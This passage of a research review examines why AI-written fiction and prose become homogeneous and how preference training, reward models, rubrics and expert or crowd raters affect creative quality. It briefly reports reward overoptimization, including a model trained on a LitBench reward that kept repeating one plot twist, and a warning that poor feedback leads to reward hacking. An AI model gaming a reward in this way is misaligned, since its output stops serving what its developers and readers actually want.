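Other studies have found less variety in collections of work produced by or with AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4's did. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a reanalysis of ideas that people had produced with and without ChatGPT. Raters had scored the ideas produced with ChatGPT as more creative, but in the most extreme case, a task to invent a toy, only 6% of them were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

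Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argue that the homogenization Doshi and Hauser found came from how they used GPT-4. Everyone who wrote on the same topic received ideas from the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran one of these prompts 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91. They then invented ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes and had GPT-4o write 30 ideas as each one. Ideas from different characters had a similarity of 83.

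When people wrote stories with access to these varied ideas, the stories were no more alike than those of people who wrote alone. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, one idea lowered similarity by 0.49 points and five ideas lowered it by 0.36, but neither change was statistically significant. Wan and Kalman had only 97 stories and estimate that they would have needed about 165 to detect differences this small reliably. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between their estimate for one idea and Doshi and Hauser's increase of 0.87 points. The result suggests that some convergence comes from using the same request for everyone, as happens when thousands of users type "Write a story".

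Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, challenge the other half of the finding, that AI help makes each piece better. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and, on the next day, another with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three arrangements:

| Who did what | Average similarity of stories (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Student wrote alone | 0.647 |
| Student planned the story, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 |
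| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI did everything, student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

The stories that AI planned and wrote were the most alike, and raters also liked them less when judging them one at a time. The change in overall quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse on a 7-point scale for students in this group than for students who worked with AI throughout. So judging single pieces sometimes penalizes the process that makes stories alike. The stories that AI planned and wrote also mixed more genres than the unaided ones (4.07 against 3.45 on average), but their combinations of genres were more alike. Every student wrote alone first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the gap with the unaided stories, but not the differences among the three AI arrangements, which the researchers assigned at random.

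The diversity of a collection can also change over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds in networks of people, AI models or both. The AI-only network started with the most diverse stories but steadily lost variety. The mixed network gained the most variety and finished as the most diverse, so a single early measurement would have ranked the two in the opposite order.

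### A million poems

A reader of one piece can miss repetition that becomes apparent in a large sample. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write about 1.13 million poems in 15 poetic forms on 248 subjects. Language models also wrote the 70,680 requests, so that no single wording would shape the results.

When asked for a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model began "Cold steel walls confine". Either line is competent when read alone. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to one family. The smallest Gemma 3 model used "plea" in 53% of its poems, but no model outside that family used it in more than 2%.

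Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". A reader of one poem will probably not see the phrase and has no reason to object if they do. If openings are independent, a reader of ten has an 84% chance of seeing it at least once and a 52% chance of seeing it at least twice.

Even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words, but each model's most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are lazy because they seldom use their long tail of rare words and rhymes.

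In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for only 12% of the rhymes. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total. Sampling 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer.

The long tail means that preference training, or whatever else caused the narrowing, hadn't eliminated the models' range. But most readers still get the common openings and rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton make no claim about the poems' quality, and their study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the repetition would bother anyone.

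### Characters called Elara

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied repetition that is almost invisible in a single story. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

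Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the total number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. With ordinary prompts, the average chance was 7.3%. Names such as Elara, Elias and Leo kept recurring. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French registry.

Models start to repeat other names when their most common ones are banned. Banning each model's 20 most common names cut the chance of a match on one of those names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but raised the chance of a match on another name to 1.4%. One Gemma model started calling its characters Hemlock. The share of English names that appear in an official registry fell from 52% to 20%, because the models responded to the ban by inventing names.

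A different method worked better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and a separate program rejected names that were too common in earlier stories. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Most of the improvement came from proposing several sets, which cut repetition by 89% even without the check against earlier stories.

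The researchers then tested whether readers preferred the more varied names. Three readers, including the lead researcher, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In the 12 pairs that set the new method against ordinary stories, the majority found the new names more natural in six, the old names more natural in two, and no difference in four. On creativity, the ordinary stories won seven of the ten decided pairs. Neither result is statistically significant. For naturalness, one side would have had to win all eight decided pairs.

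Readers who see only one story will find it hard to notice that a character has a better name than Elara, because nothing is wrong with Elara in a single story. A developer who trained a model on these pairwise choices would have little reason to adopt the method, even though it removed nearly all the repetition. A fair test would give each reader a dozen stories by the same model.

### Does taste change with exposure?

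If readers tire of a style as they meet it more often, older ratings will overstate how much people like it now. Readers would first have to learn to recognize the style, and there is some evidence that they do. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* cites a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in which people who often used language models for writing were better at detecting AI-written news.

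Readers who recognize AI prose don't necessarily dislike it. The raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* were 20 NLP experts who presumably see a lot of AI text, and on average they found passages clearer after GPT-3.5 had revised them. They also found the revised versions more exciting (−0.25 on the scale from −2 to 2). In interviews afterwards, five of them were mostly negative about AI writing and said they spotted it partly by its limited variety of words and sentence lengths.

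These experts might like each passage but dislike the style after seeing it repeatedly, as the ten-readings example predicts. They might also object to AI writing on principle, or the five might have given lower ratings than the other fifteen. The study can't separate these explanations, and most of the five had only guessed which texts were AI-written.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers preferred the human excerpts until the researchers fine-tuned the models on the work of the author being imitated. After that, the fitted probability of choosing the AI excerpt for writing quality was 58% for trained readers and 70% for lay readers. This suggests that the trained readers had objected to the models' default style. But they were trained in writing, and the study doesn't show that people develop the same taste by using AI models.

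Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI were more tolerant when they learned that a writer had used it. For example, people who thought they were good at detecting AI text judged such writers more likable. These are opinions about the writer, not the prose, and people's confidence in their skill doesn't measure how much AI text they have read. The small majority for AI passages in *The New York Times* quiz also gives no sign that lay readers have turned against the style.

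None of these studies followed the same readers over time, so a general shift in taste remains a guess. Such a shift could make a faithful reward look overoptimized. If a reward model was trained on people's choices in 2023 and new raters in 2026 reject the resulting prose, the cause could be an error in the reward model or a change in taste. Researchers could distinguish these by having the new raters also judge some of the original pairs. If their choices on those pairs have reversed, taste has changed. If they still agree with the old choices but reject the trained model's prose, the error is more likely in the reward model.

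### Readers who want one answer

One could reply that most users never read a collection. Someone who asks for a condolence letter or an explanation of a medical claim reads one answer, and a familiar one may serve them best. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people each compared five random pairs of articles about COVID-19 claims. They preferred the AI article for including the necessary information in 62% of responses and the human article in 30%. They also found the AI article more persuasive in about 62% of responses. For people who read only one answer, a model should learn from judgments of single pieces, and variety for its own sake would make their answers worse.

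The reply is strong for practical writing, but the person who requests a text often reads fewer texts of that kind than the recipient does. A recruiter, for example, may read a hundred cover letters, each from a different applicant. Each applicant can be right to prefer the polished, familiar version, but if they all choose it, the recruiter can no longer tell them apart. Even careful ratings by the applicants would not reflect this problem.

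For fiction, even a few frequent readers can change the answer. Suppose that some people read one story and the rest read ten, with the same values as before. If the model writes only varied stories, each one-time reader loses 0.1 and each frequent reader gains about 2.5, so total enjoyment is higher with varied stories once about 4% of people read ten. Familiar stories would still win a vote until frequent readers were half of the population. The case for variety therefore depends partly on whether a developer adds up enjoyment or counts votes, the same choice that arises when raters disagree about style.

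### Asking raters about collections

There are several ways to bring collections into the ratings, and all of them need more reading. The table assumes stories of 300 words, a reading speed of 240 words a minute and pay of $15 an hour:

| What a rater does | Stories read | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two stories | 2 | 2.5 minutes | $0.63 |
| Reads three earlier stories by the model, then compares two candidates for the fourth | 5 | 6 minutes | $1.56 |
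| Rates one story a day for ten days | 10 | 12.5 minutes | $3.13 |
| Compares two sets of ten stories | 20 | 25 minutes | $6.25 |

Comparing whole sets measures most directly what people want from a collection. A test needs 440 judgments to tell a 57% preference from an even split, which would cost about $2,750 instead of $275. That is affordable for an evaluation, but 40,000 judgments, one for each pair in a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, would cost $250,000 instead of $25,000. Each judgment is also less informative for training, because a single choice covers 20 stories and doesn't show which of them made the difference. Raters who see ten stories side by side may also notice repetition they would miss if they read the same stories over several months.

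Showing raters a few earlier stories first is a compromise. Raters still choose between two texts, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies, but the reward model must see the earlier stories too, or they become hidden context again. Baldo and colleagues' counseling experiment showed that extra context doesn't protect the reward from other errors.

Collecting ratings over several days comes closest to real use and would measure how quickly readers tire, but it is slow, and some people will drop out, perhaps the most bored ones. A quicker version needs only a small change to Doshi and Hauser's design, so that each rater reads six stories from the same group instead of a mixture. If readers tire of sameness, scores should fall faster from the first story to the sixth in the AI-assisted groups than in the unaided group.

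Automatic measures, such as the chance that two characters share a name, take almost no effort per story. They still need large samples, because comparing every story with every other produces many pairs without adding independent evidence. Wan and Kalman had 1,520 pairs but only 97 stories. When they analyzed the pairs, one AI idea made stories significantly more varied (p = 0.019), but when they averaged the pairs for each story, the differences between the groups were no longer significant (p = 0.10).

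These measures also don't show how much repetition a developer should allow. The strictest version of the naming method repeats names less often than human fiction does, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave the right rate open. Karouzos and colleagues' effective number of modes likewise doesn't show how many different stories a reader would want. To find out, researchers could have readers choose between sets with different amounts of repetition.

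## Supervising creative quality under each diagnosis

A developer who asks readers to choose between sets of stories still has to decide which readers to ask. Math and programming mostly avoid this problem because a program can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. In prose, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench*, two authors can answer the same prompt with different but equally valid stories. Whoever supervises a model's writing must therefore rely on somebody's judgment, and ordinary users and professional writers would judge quite differently.

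New judges help only if the old ones were the problem. Each cause of homogenized prose has its own remedy:

| Cause | How it would show | Remedy | What wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | Fresh raters from the same pool reject the most heavily trained prose | A better reward model, and stopping training earlier | New raters, if the reward model fits their choices badly too |
| Faithful average taste | Fresh raters keep choosing that prose | Different raters, or an objective that doesn't average them into one score | More choices from the same raters |
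| Narrowing by the optimizer | A slight preference among raters becomes nearly all of the output | A changed objective, such as a separate weight for variety | A more accurate reward |
| Imitation | The prose is already narrow after SFT | Different example texts | A stronger KL penalty, which holds the model to its narrow starting point |
| Repetition across pieces | Readers like each piece but tire of the set | Ratings of sets | More ratings of single pieces |

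A real model probably has several of these problems at once, and the remedies can work against each other. Raising β is a sensible response to narrowing by the optimizer. But suppose the model writes familiar prose 90% of the time after SFT, and the raters are the ones in the three-style example. No matter how high the developer sets β, the share of familiar prose won't fall below 90%, because the reward favors it too.

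Raychev and colleagues provide evidence for stopping earlier. In the run where the language model's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, the thinking judge had learned from the gold model's choices. With the same kind of judge but without that extra training, the rating at the same step was 542. The better judge therefore helped only if the developer stopped in time, and fresh raters would be the safest way to decide when to stop.

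The most useful evidence on changing the training examples comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who fine-tuned a separate model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the models' excerpts as AI-written. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers judging quality chose the AI excerpt over the MFA writer's more than half the time. The median cost was $81 per author, and models trained on more text didn't do better. So a company can replace an assistant's default style fairly cheaply. However, each of these models imitates one author, and giving every user that author's voice would replace one uniform style with another.

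### Rewards from professional edits

If average taste is the problem, professional writers are an obvious alternative to crowd workers. But asking them to choose between two AI passages wastes much of what they know, since both passages may be bad. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) proposed using their edits as the training signal. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), by the same three researchers, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, then used 1,282 edited paragraphs to build the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM).

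Each example has a writing instruction, an AI paragraph and a professional's edited version, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for both paragraphs. The most accurate version of WQRM learned to pick the edited paragraph from each pair and to predict the score of a single paragraph. It needed only 1,000 training examples. The two paragraphs in a pair have much the same content, so fewer irrelevant features can correlate with quality than when two models answer separately. Some still can, and if editors mostly cut words, a reward model may learn that shorter is better.

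The researchers tested WQRM on five sets of pairs. The table also shows how often Pangram's guess about which text was AI-written would have given the same answer:

| Test set | What the pairs compare | Who decided which text was better | WQRM | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and AI versions of them | Nobody: the researchers assumed the author's was better | 99.8% | 100.0% |
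| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Three experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | Three professional writers | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and MFA students imitating them | Nobody: the researchers assumed the author's was better | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Pairs of AI answers | Members of the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The overall accuracy of 74.3% is the unweighted average of the five test sets. It overstates how well WQRM judges quality, because a detector that only recognizes AI text gets a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror. Without that set, WQRM averages 67.9% and the detector 56.2%, so WQRM has learned something about quality beyond where a text came from.

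WQRM does no better than chance at predicting the public's choices. If the public simply had the opposite taste to professionals, WQRM would have scored well below 50%. The choices may be noisy, or they may depend on things that editors don't change, such as how well an answer follows the request. No model did well on this set, and the best, OpenAI's o3, reached only 59.6%. A developer who switched to WQRM would still lose the little information that the public's votes contain.

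The researchers also tested whether choosing edits with WQRM improves writing. They trained language models to find weak phrases in a draft, propose rewrites and apply them. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions and WQRM picked the best. Nine professional writers, without relying on WQRM's scores, ranked its pick against the first draft and a random edit. WQRM's pick had an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26.

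Overall, the writers' preferences matched WQRM's scores 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points. The scores therefore help predict what professionals prefer. But picking from 20 versions is much weaker optimization than hundreds of training steps, so the study can't show how soon a model trained on WQRM would start to exploit it.

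### Rewards from readers' votes

Fein and colleagues took the opposite approach and learned from a large crowd, the Reddit voters behind LitBench. Raw votes are a poor guide to taste, partly because earlier stories have longer to collect them, so they kept only pairs in which the winning story was posted later, the votes differed by at least 25%, and each story had at least ten votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

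This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Fein and colleagues then trained the same small reward model on looser versions of the data. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, its accuracy on the test pairs leveled off at 65%. With about a million pairs that followed the time rule but not the length rule, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Both versions did worse than the model trained on the filtered data, so cleaner pairs helped more than extra ones, at least for this kind of reward-model error.

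The best reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge. The reward model did less well on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Forty-six crowd workers compared these and preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time.

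That is a small margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories. The crowd workers may not share Reddit's taste, the 64 stories may all have been about equally good, or the reward model may work poorly on AI stories because it was trained on human ones. This comparison did use real readers, unlike the later overoptimization experiments.

Fein and colleagues also cite reports that Reddit's users, who cast these votes, are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and say that their data reflect the consensus of these groups. When they read 50 pairs of stories, they found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, and that many of the losing ones felt dry. A model trained on these votes might avoid the assistant's smooth style, but strong optimization could make it put a twist in nearly every story. This may be why the model that Baldo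 and colleagues trained on a LitBench reward kept revealing that a villain's terrible act had saved lives.

### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric, or written list of criteria, lets a developer say what good writing is instead of inferring it from raters' choices. But the judge model that applies it has to understand the words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well models can pass such ideas to each other. One model labeled texts according to a rule, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model had to write down the rule from the texts and labels alone. The researchers then compared how the original and inferred rules labeled new texts.

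They did this for about 1,200 concepts and used the trend across model sizes to estimate whether larger models would do better:

- Models can already pass on concepts that depend on local patterns, such as a surprise ending.
- Stronger models may learn to pass on concepts that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent.
- Some concepts, such as "comic voice", may stay out of reach. Adding examples to the description gave little help.

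People had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to pass on, so these qualities aren't imaginary. If a rubric includes both surprise endings and comic voice, the judge will probably score the endings more reliably, and training will favor them. This would be a Goodhart failure even if the rubric described good writing perfectly. However, the method measures communication between two models, not between a professional writer and a model, and its long-range estimates depend on the trend continuing.

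Rubrics can still be useful. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one with 12 criteria to train models on topics in the humanities and social sciences. Half of the rubric's 60 points were for "human-touch", which covers literary diversity, emotion, depth of theme and creativity. Twenty people rated more than 400 documents by the same criteria, and GPT-4.1's scores agreed with the majority ratings 91% of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored the training data, agreed 86% of the time.

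Qwen3-30B-A3B used this rubric to choose the better text in about 210,000 pairs, and the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on these choices with DPO. Qwen3-8B's average score on tests of emotion, role-playing, writing and social reasoning rose from 62.04 to 63.54.

The researchers then made the comparisons harder by having a model write a slightly worse version of the better text in each pair, with lower human-touch scores but still readable. Training on these close pairs raised the average to 65.35. Peng and colleagues call the tests "human-preference" benchmarks, but judge models, mostly versions of Claude, did much of the scoring. In a separate blind test on 120 prompts, people preferred the model trained on close pairs 50% of the time and its strongest rival 31% of the time, with ties in the rest. That supports the improvement, but people compared finished answers, so we don't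 know which criteria mattered.

### Human writing as the preferred answer

A developer could try to make model prose less uniform by labeling human writing as the preferred answer in every pair. Peng and colleagues tried this too. They selected web documents, had a model write an instruction that each document could answer, and had it answer that instruction. They then used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to prefer the web document to the model's answer.

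The average score was 60.53 after training, down from 62.04 before. On a creative writing benchmark, the score fell from 58.65 to 55.13. Peng and colleagues think the model learned superficial signs of where a text came from. Their evidence is that the loss fell much faster than with the rubric's pairs, as it would if the two texts in each pair were easy to tell apart.

DPO's formula explains why easy pairs teach so little. The influence of a pair on training is proportional to

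1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the lead in implied reward that training has already given the preferred text. When g is 0, this is 0.5. If a few mannerisms of web pages are enough to raise g to 4, it drops to 0.018, and the pair has almost nothing left to teach about plot or imagery.

But the web documents may also have been worse. The model's answer scored higher on the rubric in 77.6% of pairs and the web document in 15.7%, although Peng and colleagues suspect that the scores favored the model's own writing. A language model had also cleaned up the web documents, so the preferred text wasn't purely human. The experiment can't distinguish learning the wrong cues from learning to imitate mediocre web pages.

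Better human writing would solve the problem of averaged rater taste but not that of an overoptimized proxy. Pangram's perfect score on Synthetic Mirror shows that a program can tell paragraphs by award-winning authors from AI imitations without measuring quality. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to do the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by using human books as examples to imitate, with no AI text as the rejected option. Comparing two human texts, as LitBench does, also avoids it.

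### What companies have published about training for writing

Some of these experiments come from companies that build models. In *Beyond Correctness*, ByteDance's Seed team concluded from tests against trained annotators that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect objective errors and don't capture creativity, style or emotional effect. The team suggests that reward models may need to reason before scoring a text.

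*BridgeAlign*, co-written by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that preference training suits the humanities better than SFT on fixed answers, because humanities questions rarely have one right answer. In its comparison, SFT on the same material lowered the average score slightly, to 61.67. Salesforce AI Research, where two of WQRM's three creators worked, favors learning from professionals' edits and warns that feedback from untrained people or uncalibrated models can lead to reward hacking.

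OpenAI's account of its goblins concerns a live product. The other three sources are research papers that involve small models or drafts edited after they were written. The papers show which methods these companies have tried, but the companies' commercial assistants may learn to write in another way.

### How far professional writers agree

Professional judgment can replace the answer key only if professionals largely agree. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained readers agreed more on closeness to an author's style (kappa of 0.58) than on quality (0.41), while lay readers hardly agreed on either (0.10 and 0.08).

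These numbers also limit how accurate any reward model can be. Let q be the share of readers who choose one of the two excerpts. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs, and it follows that even a perfect reward model can match a randomly chosen reader at most

(1 + √kappa) / 2

of the time. For quality, this is 82% for the trained readers and 64% for the lay readers. WQRM's 66% agreement with professionals looks better against a ceiling of 82% than against 100%, although that study used different writers and passages.

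The trained readers must have shared some standard of quality beyond a dislike of the mannerisms of AI prose. Their agreement on quality rose to 0.67 when the models had been fine-tuned on an author's books, even though Pangram could hardly detect those models' excerpts.

Agreement also depends on the texts and the procedure. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 university-trained annotators, most from the humanities and social sciences, scored AI writing and reached a kappa of 0.71. They weren't professional authors. Each scored nine texts for the same instruction, which may have made differences in quality easier to see. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts judged Spanish microfiction and agreed most on two pieces by an expert author. Experts may find it easier to agree that a piece is accomplished than to rank weaker ones.

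Their judgment could still reflect a house style, so it isn't necessarily the true standard. Fein and colleagues cite research that found great uniformity in the required reading of MFA programs, and they take it as a sign that people's preferences for creative work converge. It could equally mean that the programs teach one taste. To show that MFA writers represent the profession, Chakrabarty and colleagues note that 17 of the 20 young writers whom *The New Yorker* chose in 2010 as central to their generation had MFAs. This also suggests that one kind of school trains many of the people who write, publish and judge literary fiction.

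Some researchers build this prestige directly into their reward models. For a later version of WQRM, the researchers added paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and paragraphs that MFA students had published in prestigious magazines, each scored 7.5. That model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. Only five of the 50 authors it scored were in the added data, so the result isn't circular, but the scale is still based on the assumption that prizes measure quality.

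### Should experts overrule readers?

The simplest objection to expert supervision is that it overrides what most people choose. Lay readers slightly preferred the AI excerpts, so an assistant that wrote to please MFA graduates would give many users prose they like less. Most users also aren't asking for literary fiction.

Expert supervision could also make prose more uniform, because experts agree with each other more than lay readers do. Suppose a reward model perfectly fits the choices of the trained readers, who chose the human excerpts 73% of the time, and the reference model writes equally often in the human and AI styles. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would write in the human style about 20,000 times as often as in the AI style. If the reward model instead fit the lay readers, who preferred the AI style 57% of the time, the optimal model would write in the AI style only about 17 times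 as often as in the human style. A developer who replaced the raters but kept the objective could therefore make the prose much more uniform, in whatever style the experts currently favor.

The case for expert raters is that quick lay ratings may not reflect what lay readers would choose with more time. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models provide some indirect evidence. Readers compared both the fine-tuned and the ordinary AI prose with excerpts by MFA writers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, lay readers would choose the fine-tuned prose over the ordinary AI prose about 64% of the time, and trained readers about 79%. Both groups therefore seem to prefer prose modeled on acclaimed authors to the default style, which suggests that expert ratings would push models in a direction that lay readers also like. These percentages are only estimates, because no reader compared the two kinds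 of AI prose directly and the fine-tuned models covered 30 of the 50 authors.

If that estimate is right, part of the problem is the choices that lay raters get. Raters who see two passages in the default style can't reward any other style. Developers could have professionals write or edit one passage in each pair and still let lay raters decide. Some pairs would need professional work on both sides, or the reward model could learn to detect which passage a professional had worked on.

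Where lay readers and experts still disagree, having the lay readers reread the same pairs slowly would show whether training on expert judgments serves the lay readers' own considered taste. If few of them change their minds, the case for overruling them depends entirely on the experts' authority.
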